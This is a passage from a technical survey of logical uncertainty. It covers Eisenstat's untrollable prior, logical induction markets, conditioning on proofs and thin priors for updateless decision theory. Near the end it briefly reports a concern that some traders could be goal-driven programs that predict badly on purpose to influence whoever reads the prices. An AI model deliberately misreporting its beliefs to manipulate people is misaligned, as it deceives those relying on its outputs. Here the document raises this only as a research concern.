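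Eisenstat makes two changes. First, the process checks only for contradictions that follow from the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". For instance, it discards "not A" once it has kept "A and B", but it may keep both "every number has property F" and "7 does not have property F". Second, the order of the draws represents the order in which the agent will learn things. When the agent sees a proof of t as its nth piece of information, it conditions on "the nth announcement is t" rather than on "t is true", which would only mean that t turns up somewhere in the sequence.

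This removes the difference between assuming an axiom and conditioning on it. Once the first announcement is t, the process continues exactly as if t had been an axiom from the start. In the example of two independent sentences A and B, conditioning on "A or B" gives A a probability of 5/8, the same as when "A or B" was an axiom. This also removes the odd effect of the redundant axiom. If the next announcement is A, the probability of B becomes 1/2, as it would have without "A or B".

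The same change stops the troll. Suppose φ and "not φ" each have weight 1/4, ψ_1 and "not ψ_1" each have 1/8, ψ_2 and "not ψ_2" each have 1/16, and so on. The implications "φ implies ψ_n" also need some weight, but assume it is negligible. At the start, φ has probability 1/2. After the troll announces "φ implies ψ_1", the value of φ depends on which of four sentences comes up first.

| First of the four to come up | Chance | Chance that φ is then true |
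|---|---|---|
| φ | 1/3 | 1 |
| not φ | 1/3 | 0 |
| ψ_1 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| not ψ_1 | 1/6 | 0 |

The probability of φ is therefore 1/3 + 1/12, or about 0.42. Conditioning the same prior on the truth of "φ implies ψ_1" would have given 1/3. The difference grows as the troll continues.

| Implications announced | P(φ), conditioning on truth | P(φ), conditioning on announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
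| 1 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.35 |
| no limit | 0 | 0.35 |

The right-hand column can't fall below 1/4, whatever the troll announces. As long as φ is consistent with the announcements so far, the next announcement is φ with a chance of at least μ(φ). By the same reasoning it is "not φ" with a chance of at least μ(not φ). So, until the announcements settle φ,

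μ(φ) ≤ P(φ) ≤ 1 − μ(not φ).

Eisenstat's prior satisfies all of the trolling theorem's assumptions about the prior itself, since a program can compute it to any accuracy. With the weights above, the chance that neither φ nor "not φ" comes up in twenty draws is about one in a million, so a program can estimate P(φ) closely by working through short sequences of draws. The prior avoids trolling only because the agent conditions on a different proposition. It becomes trollable again if the agent conditions on truth, as the left-hand column shows.

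### Why the probabilities converge

Demski proves that the probability does not swing back and forth forever, which the bounds alone would allow. A comment below *An Untrollable Mathematician* tidies up one step of the proof. The argument is roughly as follows.

If the announcements eventually settle φ, its probability goes to 0 or 1 and stays there. Suppose they never do. For any small margin ε, we can choose a finite set S of sentences that contains φ and "not φ" and is large enough that the sentences outside it have a combined weight below ε × μ(φ).

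1. Consider the random draws that would follow any given announcement, including those the process discards. Each draw is φ with chance μ(φ), and lies outside S with a chance below ε × μ(φ). The chance that a sentence outside S comes up before φ is therefore below ε. In every other run, sentences in S alone settle φ. Either the process keeps φ when it comes up, or earlier draws from S have already decided its truth value.
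2. Whether the process keeps a sentence from S depends on which combinations of truth values for S are still possible. There are finitely many combinations, and an announcement can only rule more of them out. After some announcement, number N say, no further combination disappears.
3. Take any two stages after N and imagine the same draws following each. Both runs keep and discard the same sentences until one from outside S comes up. They can disagree about φ only if this happens before φ comes up, so the two probabilities of φ differ by less than ε.

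Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the probability of φ converges. In the example, let S contain φ, the first ten ψs and their negations. The remaining sentences have a total weight of 1/2,048, compared with 1/4 for φ. The troll's announcements about the later ψs can therefore change the probability of φ by at most about 0.002.

The limit does not depend on the order of the announcements either, because the argument uses only which combinations are eventually ruled out, and the same sentences rule out the same combinations in any order. If the announcements eventually include every theorem of Peano arithmetic, each theorem ends up with probability 1, and the limit is a coherent distribution over complete extensions of arithmetic. A program can approximate this limit but not compute it. No general method can calculate N, because a program that used it could compute the limit to any accuracy.

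An agent can therefore learn logic by conditioning alone and still settle on coherent beliefs. It needs no second update except for rounding errors, which it can decide in advance to keep as small as it likes.

### Where the prior is weak

A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* objected that the troll keeps most of its power. The weights add up to 1, so fewer than a hundred sentences can have a weight above 1%. For all the others, the guaranteed range includes almost everything from 0 to 1. Suppose φ and "not φ" have weight 0.001 each, and φ implies ten simpler sentences, which have weight 0.04 each, as do their negations. Announcing the ten implications lowers the probability of φ from 0.5 to about 0.003, because the process usually settles the simpler sentences first and treats them much like fair coins. The convergence proof still applies, so the swings eventually die down,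 but this may take extremely long for a long sentence.

The prior also builds in few logical relations. An agent that uses it learns that "every number has property F" implies "7 has property F" only when that implication is announced. Garber's reasoner is similar and needs certainty only about truths that depend on "and", "or" and "not".

Even that much may be too demanding. In *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018), Appel points out that people are often unsure whether a long formula built from "and", "or" and "not" can be true, whereas Eisenstat's agent never is. A program can find out by trying every combination of truth values, but the number of combinations doubles with each added basic sentence.

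A more serious problem is that the agent learns less from confirmed instances. In the pool of 22 sentences from the section on Christiano's paradox, conditioning on the truth of ten instances raised the general claim's probability to 0.99, while building them in as axioms raised it only to 0.50. Under Eisenstat's prior an announcement works like an axiom, so once the agent knows that the claim implies its instances, ten confirmed instances bring the claim to 0.50. The paradox disappears because proving an instance now has the same effect as reading it off a machine, but only because the agent learns as little from either as it did from the axioms. If the pool also contains an eleventh, unconfirmed instance, that instance has probability 5/8, and an unconfirmed instance would still have probability 5/8 after a thousand confirmed ones.

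The agent also learns nothing about the source of the announcements. A commenter who explained the prior to other readers called its way of avoiding trolls "a bit cheaty" for this reason. No matter how long a troll has shown it only consequences of φ, the agent expects the next sentence to come from the same fixed distribution μ. It is also sure that φ or "not φ" will eventually be announced, but neither ever is if the announcements are all theorems and φ is undecidable. In that case, if each has weight 1/4, the agent keeps assigning a probability of at least 1/2 to one of the two being announced next.

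So the agent considers where its information comes from, as recommended in the remark about the ball pit, but its account of the source is crude and usually false. Convergence is a property of the prior and holds for any consistent sequence of announcements, including one chosen by an adversary. The agent may still forecast that sequence very poorly.

### Attempts to add learning

Appel tried to let the agent discover further rules that the announcements obey. A rule here is a program that reads a list of sentences and accepts or rejects it within a set time. One program might reject any list that contains both "this machine outputs A" and "not A", which amounts to trusting the machine. The process draws programs at random. It removes any that run too slowly, reject the announcements so far, or would reject both a sentence and its negation as the next announcement. The remaining programs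 influence whether the sentence or its negation comes next, in proportion to their weight.

Appel uses programs with a time limit, rather than programs that print endless lists of truths, to keep P(φ) computable. A list-printing program could take any length of time to add φ, so nobody could calculate P(φ) to a given accuracy by a known deadline. Appel describes the benefits as informal expectations and reports a flaw in the process, which drops a rule if it reaches a position where the rule forbids both φ and "not φ". This can happen to useful rules, so an agent may become nearly certain that a rule every announcement has obeyed will one day stop applying.

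Demski later found a general obstacle in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), which continues the work on trolls by asking what an agent can learn from a speaker who chooses what to reveal. Suppose a speaker recites the theorems of arithmetic, and the agent is certain that whatever the speaker says is true. Suppose the agent can also learn the speaker's habits, so that after enough theorems it gives a probability of at least 60% to the hypothesis that the speaker is following a particular program that will eventually list every theorem. It must then give every theorem a probability of at least 60%, including those it has not heard yet, and every refutable sentence at most 40%. No computable agent can do this, because no algorithm can separate the theorems from the refutable sentences. Eisenstat's agent trusts the announcements and avoids the contradiction by never learning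 the speaker's habits.

This suggests that the prior learns poorly partly because of its other properties, though weaker kinds of learning may still be possible. In *Radical Probabilism*, Demski grants that conditioning on the order of announcements restores convergence, but suspects that all such solutions will "either be really dumb, or uncomputable". *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, likewise finds that conditioning a prior on proofs captures mathematical intuition poorly, unless one restricts the subject and designs the prior carefully.

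### Trusting later beliefs without predicting them

This drawback would be acceptable if rational agents had to condition on proofs. Demski had defended this requirement by arguing that an agent should approve in advance of how it will respond to a proof. *Questioning GLS-Coherence* (2016), written after the trolling theorem, concedes that the provability prior solved the two-update problem only by giving up nearly every other property people wanted from logical uncertainty, and that the defence failed to distinguish two kinds of approval.

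An agent approves of its later beliefs in a Bayesian sense if they equal its present probabilities conditional on the evidence it will have seen. It approves of them for planning if it expects good results from the plans it will make with them. For the second kind it is enough that the agent would defer to its later self:

P(φ | the later beliefs are f, and f gives φ probability p) = p.

Deferring to its later self forces an agent to condition only if the agent already knows exactly how that later self will respond to each piece of evidence. An agent with limited computing power can trust the result of a long calculation it has not yet done, just as a person can trust a calculator without knowing what it will display. It can do so even if the result turns out to differ from its present conditional probabilities.

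## Logical induction: giving up the demand that every update be Bayesian

Logical induction produces a reasoner that trusts its later beliefs without having to update by conditioning. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market for mathematical sentences. The reasoner may change its prices in any way, as long as no efficient program can make unlimited money by trading at them while risking only a limited amount.

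### Prices, theorems and traders

Each sentence φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for φ on day n is the price P_n(φ) at which it will buy or sell that share. A deductive process publishes theorems as a growing sequence of finite sets of sentences, D_1, D_2 and so on. For example, D_n could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

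A trader is a program that computes each day how many shares to buy and sell at that day's prices. It is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price never makes it switch abruptly from buying to selling.

We value a trader's position on day n under every assignment of truth values that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the sentences in D_n true. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit over time. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

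Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. Until the theorem appears in the deductive process, the trader might lose everything it has spent, but from then on its profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit. A trader can also profit from two sentences φ and ψ even if the axioms prove neither. If φ costs 20 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" appears in the deductive process, those shares are together worth at least $10.

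This criterion is weaker than a ban on Dutch books because it covers only bookmakers that are efficient programs, and a single sure gain doesn't violate it. Like the forecaster of alternating bits, a logical inductor may sell a ticket and buy it back at a higher price, but it can't keep doing so in a way that an efficient trader could recognise.

It follows that every price converges and that the limiting prices form a coherent distribution. If a price kept swinging, a trader could profit from it forever. Prices can also become accurate before a proof is found. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the only way to prove this from the axioms is one input at a time, by running the program. On day n, the price of "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches $1 as n grows, even if running the program on input n takes vastly longer than n days. Garrabrant and colleagues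 compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

If a list of sentences looks random to every efficient trader, the sentences' prices approach the frequency with which they are true. The price of "this distant digit of pi is a 7" therefore approaches 10 cents if no trader can quickly predict such digits.

### How the algorithm sets prices

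Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that produces a logical inductor for any deductive process. It works through a list of all efficient traders, and trader k may not trade before day k. For each trader, the algorithm runs one copy with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on. It multiplies the orders of trader k's copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b), and shrinks any order that could take the copy over its budget.

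On day n, the algorithm adds up everyone's orders and looks for prices at which the combined order can earn at most 2^−n dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The proof that such prices exist uses an adjustment that raises the price of every share the traders want to buy, to at most $1, and lowers the price of every share they want to sell, to no less than zero. Since the orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of prices that this adjustment leaves unchanged. At those prices the traders as a group buy only shares that cost $1 and sell only shares that cost nothing, so they can't make a profit. The algorithm searches until it finds prices close enough to these.

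Unless traders' orders vary continuously with price, a stable price may not exist. For the sentence "my price on day n is below 50 cents", for example, no price would be stable if a trader bought the share at any price below 50 cents and sold it at any other price. With continuous orders, a stable price exists, and on a series of such sentences the prices approach 50 cents.

The traders' combined profit is less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. All the copies together can lose at most $2, the sum of b × 2^(−k−b). If one copy had unlimited profits, the combined profit would therefore be unlimited too, which contradicts the $1 limit, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

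The same arithmetic gives a counterpart to the regret bound for mixtures, in which a hypothesis of weight 2^−k can beat the whole mixture by at most k bits. The copy of trader k with budget b can never make more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. A trader that reinvests all its money doubles it for every bit by which it predicts better than the prices, so a copy that starts with $1 can beat the market by at most about k + 2.6 bits.

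### New traders and new hypotheses

Suppose the first trader gives φ a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.3. Each orders shares in proportion to the difference between its probability and the price. Ignoring budgets and rounding, the price on day 1 is 0.9, because only the first trader is active. On day 2 the second trader joins with half the first one's weight, and their orders cancel at a price of (2 × 0.9 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.7. The price has fallen although nobody has observed or proved anything. This is a second update, much like the one that adding "alternate" caused in the growing mixture.

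A trader needs much less information than a hypothesis in a mixture, which has to assign a probability to all the data. If φ costs less than "not not φ", a trader can buy φ and sell "not not φ" without interpreting φ. Traders can also use the current prices, which reflect everyone else's orders. Garrabrant and colleagues think this is a large part of why the method works, since each trader can correct one small inconsistency and leave the rest to others.

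Late traders can do little damage because all the copies of trader k together can lose at most 2^(1−k) dollars. For the twentieth trader, that is about two millionths of a dollar. Sterkenburg and de Heide's forward-only credit limits the harm from newcomers in a similar way.

Putnam's argument still applies to the daily prices, because they are computable. But generating the sequence that defeats them requires running the market itself, which takes too long for any efficient trader to exploit the pattern. The limiting prices do better. If the language includes symbols for an infinite sequence of bits that the axioms do not constrain, the limiting price of any finite string of these bits is at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's mixture gives it. No program can compute these limiting prices, although the daily prices converge to them.

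### Adding an axiom or conditioning on it

Demski first noticed the two-update problem as a difference between conditioning on a sentence ψ and adding it as an axiom. In a logical inductor, the price of φ conditional on ψ is P_n(φ and ψ) / P_n(ψ), capped at 1. The cap is necessary because early prices can be badly incoherent. For example, if "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents on day 17 and ψ costs 1 cent, the ratio is 12.

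Even so, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor on ψ produces another logical inductor, for the original theory with ψ added. They call this closure under conditioning. It holds roughly because traders can build conditional bets from ordinary shares, as a comment on *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out. Suppose a share of "φ and ψ" costs 30 cents and a share of ψ costs 50 cents, so the price of φ conditional on ψ is 60 cents. A trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" and sells 0.6 of a share of ψ, which costs nothing overall. If ψ is false, all these shares are worthless. If ψ is true, the trader gains 40 cents when φ is true and loses 60 cents when φ is false, as if it had paid 60 cents for φ. Anyone who could exploit the conditional prices could therefore exploit the original ones.

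For example, the limiting price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" lies strictly between $0 and $1, because the axioms neither prove nor refute it. Conditioning on this sentence gives a logical inductor for the stronger theory that adds it as an axiom.

The theorem also covers infinite lists of axioms that an efficient program can generate. On day n, one conditions on the first n axioms. So one can get a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic by starting with a logical inductor that assumes no theory and conditioning it on the Peano axioms. Coin-toss priors failed here because the joint probability of the axioms shrank to zero. A logical inductor's limiting prices keep that probability above zero for any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list.

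Conditioning on ψ and adding it as an axiom therefore both give logical inductors for the same theory, with the same guarantees, and in the limit both give the theory's theorems a price of $1. But many different markets satisfy the criterion. Two of them can disagree on any given day, and even in the limit they need not agree about sentences that the theory neither proves nor disproves.

The bits 01010101 show how large the difference on a given day can be. Suppose one trader treats the bits as tosses of a fair coin. A second trader, with 1/64 of the first one's weight, joins after the eighth bit and expects the bits to alternate. Both order shares in the same simple way as before. If nobody has told the market any of the bits, it has these prices:

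| Sentence | Fair-coin trader | Alternating trader | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first eight bits are 01010101 | 1/256 | 1 | 0.0192 |
| The first nine bits are 010101010 | 1/512 | 1 | 0.0173 |

Conditioning on the first eight bits gives a probability of 0.0173 / 0.0192, or 0.90, that the ninth is a 0. If the deductive process had instead published the eight bits as they arrived, the traders could disagree only about the ninth bit, and the price of a 0 would be (64 × 0.5 + 1) / 65, or 0.51. Conditioning gives the newcomer retroactive credit because a market that has not seen the bits still has a price for 01010101 that the newcomer can push up.

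If the bits keep alternating, either kind of logical inductor will eventually be nearly certain of each next bit. The two updates still agree less closely than in Eisenstat's untrollable prior, where they match exactly.

### What a proof does to the prices

A Bayesian who learns ψ sets the price of φ to its earlier price conditional on ψ. A logical inductor need not do this when the deductive process publishes ψ. Suppose φ costs 80 cents conditional on ψ today, and ψ is published overnight. Tomorrow φ might cost 70 cents, because another trader has joined, the existing traders have had more time to calculate, and ψ has ruled out some truth assignments, which changes how much some traders can afford to bet. The logical induction criterion doesn't even require the price of ψ to reach $1 by tomorrow.

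A single 10-cent difference does no harm. But suppose there is an endless series of such pairs of sentences, the deductive process settles each ψ in reasonable time, and φ always trades 10 cents below its conditional price once ψ is proved. A trader could sell φ conditionally at 80 cents and buy it back at 70 after the proof, as in Lewis and Teller's Dutch book. It would make unlimited money while risking little at any time. The differences can persist only if no efficient trader can predict their direction.

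In place of conditioning, Garrabrant and colleagues prove a property they call no expected net update. Take any list of sentences φ_1, φ_2, … that an efficient program can generate, and let f(n) be some day after n. Then

P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n(P_f(n)(φ_n)),

where ≈ means that the difference shrinks to zero as n grows. E_n is the expected value according to the market's own prices on day n. The market can have such expectations because arithmetic can describe the program that sets its prices, so there are shares in sentences like "φ will cost more than 70 cents on day f(n)". If a later price of 90 cents and one of 30 cents are equally likely, today's price should be about 60 cents. If it stayed lower on such sentences, a trader could keep buying them now and selling them later.

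A second version of the theorem applies only to later cases that meet a chosen condition, such as ψ costing nearly $1. If the deductive process is sure to settle ψ by day f(n), today's conditional price of φ should roughly equal the market's current expected price for φ after a proof of ψ. The conditional price of 80 cents is therefore still a forecast. After the proof, φ may cost 70 or 90 cents, as long as the expected price was about 80. A Bayesian who learned only ψ would have to price φ at exactly 80 cents.

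A logical inductor also trusts its later beliefs. Even if it currently gives φ a low probability, its probability for φ, given that it will later assign φ more than 95%, is roughly at least 95%. This is close to the condition at the end of the last section, but it has to allow for an exception. Let φ be the sentence "on day f(n), the price of this sentence will be below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, φ is false, so the inductor should not trust that price. The theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition "the later price is above p" with a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 just above p. The inductor gives this φ a very low probability given a later price of exactly 50 cents, but about 50% given only that the later price is extremely close to 50 cents.

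### No guarantee for any particular day

All these results concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on any finite number of days does not stop a market from being a logical inductor. The market could set every price to zero on day 23, ignore the first million proofs, or respond to them at random, and still satisfy the criterion. Bayes' rule, by contrast, determines whether each update is correct.

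There is also no general way to compute how long convergence takes. Suppose a program could compute, for any theorem φ and any margin, a day after which the price of φ would stay within that margin of $1. We could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching the sentence's price. If the sentence has a proof, the search finds it. If it has none, its limiting price is below $1, so for some margin the price would be outside that margin after the day the program gave, which would show that no proof exists. Since no program can decide provability for every sentence, no program can compute these days for every theorem and margin.

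The algorithm is more definite than the criterion because it specifies a price for every sentence on every day. But those prices depend on the order in which it lists traders and searches for prices, which Garrabrant and colleagues leave open. They compare logical induction to Solomonoff induction as a theoretical ideal and do not intend it for practical use. Sterkenburg objects that Solomonoff induction gives little guidance about what to do at any finite stage, and the same objection applies to logical induction. Logical induction has the advantages that a program can run it and that its criterion rules out some policies, such as always ignoring a kind of proof that turns out to matter.

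### Evidence older than the trader

The second update was hardest to handle when a new hypothesis explained old data, as general relativity explained Mercury's orbit. A trader that joins late can't profit directly from such data. Once the deductive process has published a fact and its price has reached $1, buying a share that pays $1 earns nothing. If prices already reflect the first eight bits, 01010101, a trader that discovers the alternating pattern can make money only from the ninth bit onwards.

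If the market's prices do not yet reflect the bits, conditioning on the bits can give the newcomer credit for them, as in the example above. One could therefore keep observations out of the deductive process and condition on them only when making a prediction. This helps much less with proofs, because traders can work out theorems for themselves, and prices then reflect those theorems even if no one publishes them.

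Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors solve the problem of old evidence in "a weak sense". They get better over time at finding patterns in data they have already seen and using them in new predictions. This is possible because a trader can examine old data before deciding what to buy, even though it can't bet on that data. But Garrabrant and colleagues think a full solution would explain how to come up with new theories, whereas a logical inductor just tries every efficient method of finding patterns, one after another.

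Eisenstat suggested how a late hypothesis might still benefit from old evidence. A trader can bet in advance on a method of generating hypotheses, and it grows rich if the method's hypotheses keep predicting well. When the method later produces a new hypothesis that fits the old data, the trader has money to back it, although the hypothesis itself earns nothing for fitting that data.

Suppose a trader always finds the simplest program that fits the data so far and bets on that program's next prediction. Its success on many earlier sequences has given it as much influence on the price as all the other traders combined. It now sees 01010101 and finds the program "alternate". It gives the next bit a 97% chance of being 0, while the others still give it 48%, so the price rises to about 73 cents. With forward-only credit and no sponsor, "alternate" raised the forecast to only 49%.

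The sponsor doesn't have to be able to run the method. Solomonoff induction is not computable, so it can't be a trader, but its probabilities are well defined. A trader can bet that later prices will move towards those probabilities, and other traders may follow if that trader is right often enough.

As explained earlier, retroactive credit is safe when a rule fixes the weights before the data arrive. Eisenstat's trader commits to such a rule and risks its own money if the rule is bad. A trader that fits a program to every random string will soon lose its budget. In 1915, a trader with a record of backing theories that explained a known anomaly without adjustable constants could have raised the odds on general relativity before the 1919 eclipse.

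However, the suggestion is informal. No theorem shows how quickly a good method would attract money, and a method without a track record gets no help. The suggestion also shifts part of the problem to describing the method, which someone has to do precisely before it has any successes. Physicists in 1915 would have struggled to give such a description of whatever persuaded them.

### What traders learn behind the scenes

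It is often hard to tell why a price has changed. When φ falls from 80 cents to 70, the reason may be a theorem, a new trader or a calculation inside an existing trader. A change in a Bayesian's probability, by contrast, can be traced to the evidence and the conditional probability that produced it. In 2017, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter presentation of logical induction by its inventors, conceded that the updating mechanism "is not very transparent" and left open whether a more principled account of individual updates exists.

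Benson-Tilsen argues that this matters most for computations. Suppose we ask a logical inductor about a distant binary digit of pi. At first the price of "the digit is a 1" is near 50 cents. Later some trader works out the digit and trades on the result, and the price moves close to $0 or $1. The inductor has learned the digit, but it never took the digit as an input and updated on it. So there is no good way to ask what it would have believed if the calculation had come out differently.

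Conditional prices do not supply the answer, because once the digit is known to be a 0, "the digit is a 1" has a price near zero, and prices conditional on a false sentence carry few guarantees. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives an example of how they can go wrong. A program may take either $5 or $10, and it chooses whichever has the higher expected payoff according to the conditional prices. A trader with most of the market's money bets that taking the $10 would turn out badly, so the program takes the $5. The bets on what would happen if it took the $10 are then void, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same again the next day. According to a reply below the post, this particular example can be fixed by making the prices respect "and", "or" and "not" and giving every sentence already proved a price of $1.

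The lack of an explicit update also matters for agents that want to keep to earlier plans. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a standard puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, but once you have seen heads, paying only loses you $10. An agent using *updateless* decision theory pays anyway, because it chooses its policy using the probabilities it held before the toss.

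If a distant digit of pi replaces the coin, an agent would like to commit to paying before it calculates the digit, but not afterward. A Bayesian could go back to the prior, but *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* objects that a logical inductor has no such prior. Using its prices from the first day would not help much, because on that day the inductor is ignorant not only of the digit but of nearly everything else, including what would follow from paying.

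Benson-Tilsen therefore asks for a *thin logical prior*. It should be easy enough to compute that refining it does not bring in further logical facts, but it should still represent the consequences of different policies. An agent should be able to supply it with the results of calculations explicitly, as a Bayesian supplies evidence. This is difficult because working out the consequences of a policy is itself a calculation, so the prior must contain a good deal of information without acquiring it in the way it is meant to avoid. The prior may contain some logical facts from the start, because only facts learned later put the agent in conflict with its earlier self.

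Benson-Tilsen contrasts this with a "small" prior, a finite set of beliefs that the agent computes once and uses to decide which calculations to run next. An agent with a small prior would be stable, but only trivially: we could say only that it does whatever seemed best when it computed the prior.

A reply to Benson-Tilsen argues that hidden learning is a problem even for someone who only wants accurate beliefs. Some traders could be programs with their own aims, willing to predict badly if doing so influences whoever reads the prices. One might then have good reason to distrust the market at a finite stage, even after it has had ample time to work out every relevant fact. The guarantees of logical induction don't rule this out, because they apply only in the long run.

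Demski and colleagues continue the study of trust between an agent's earlier and later selves by asking when an agent would not want to modify its later decisions. They adopt the principle that the earlier self may be unable to predict what the later one will do, and so has to trust it on more general grounds. They prove that an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its payoff depends only on its behaviour. They find this unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later self. For an agent that chooses one action at a time, they also have to assume in their first proof that its choices coordinate well. They object that this comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

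Both agents make every choice using a prior that they never update. When the coin is a digit of pi, such an agent would need a prior under which the digit remains uncertain however long the agent calculates. Benson-Tilsen's open problem is to find such a prior.
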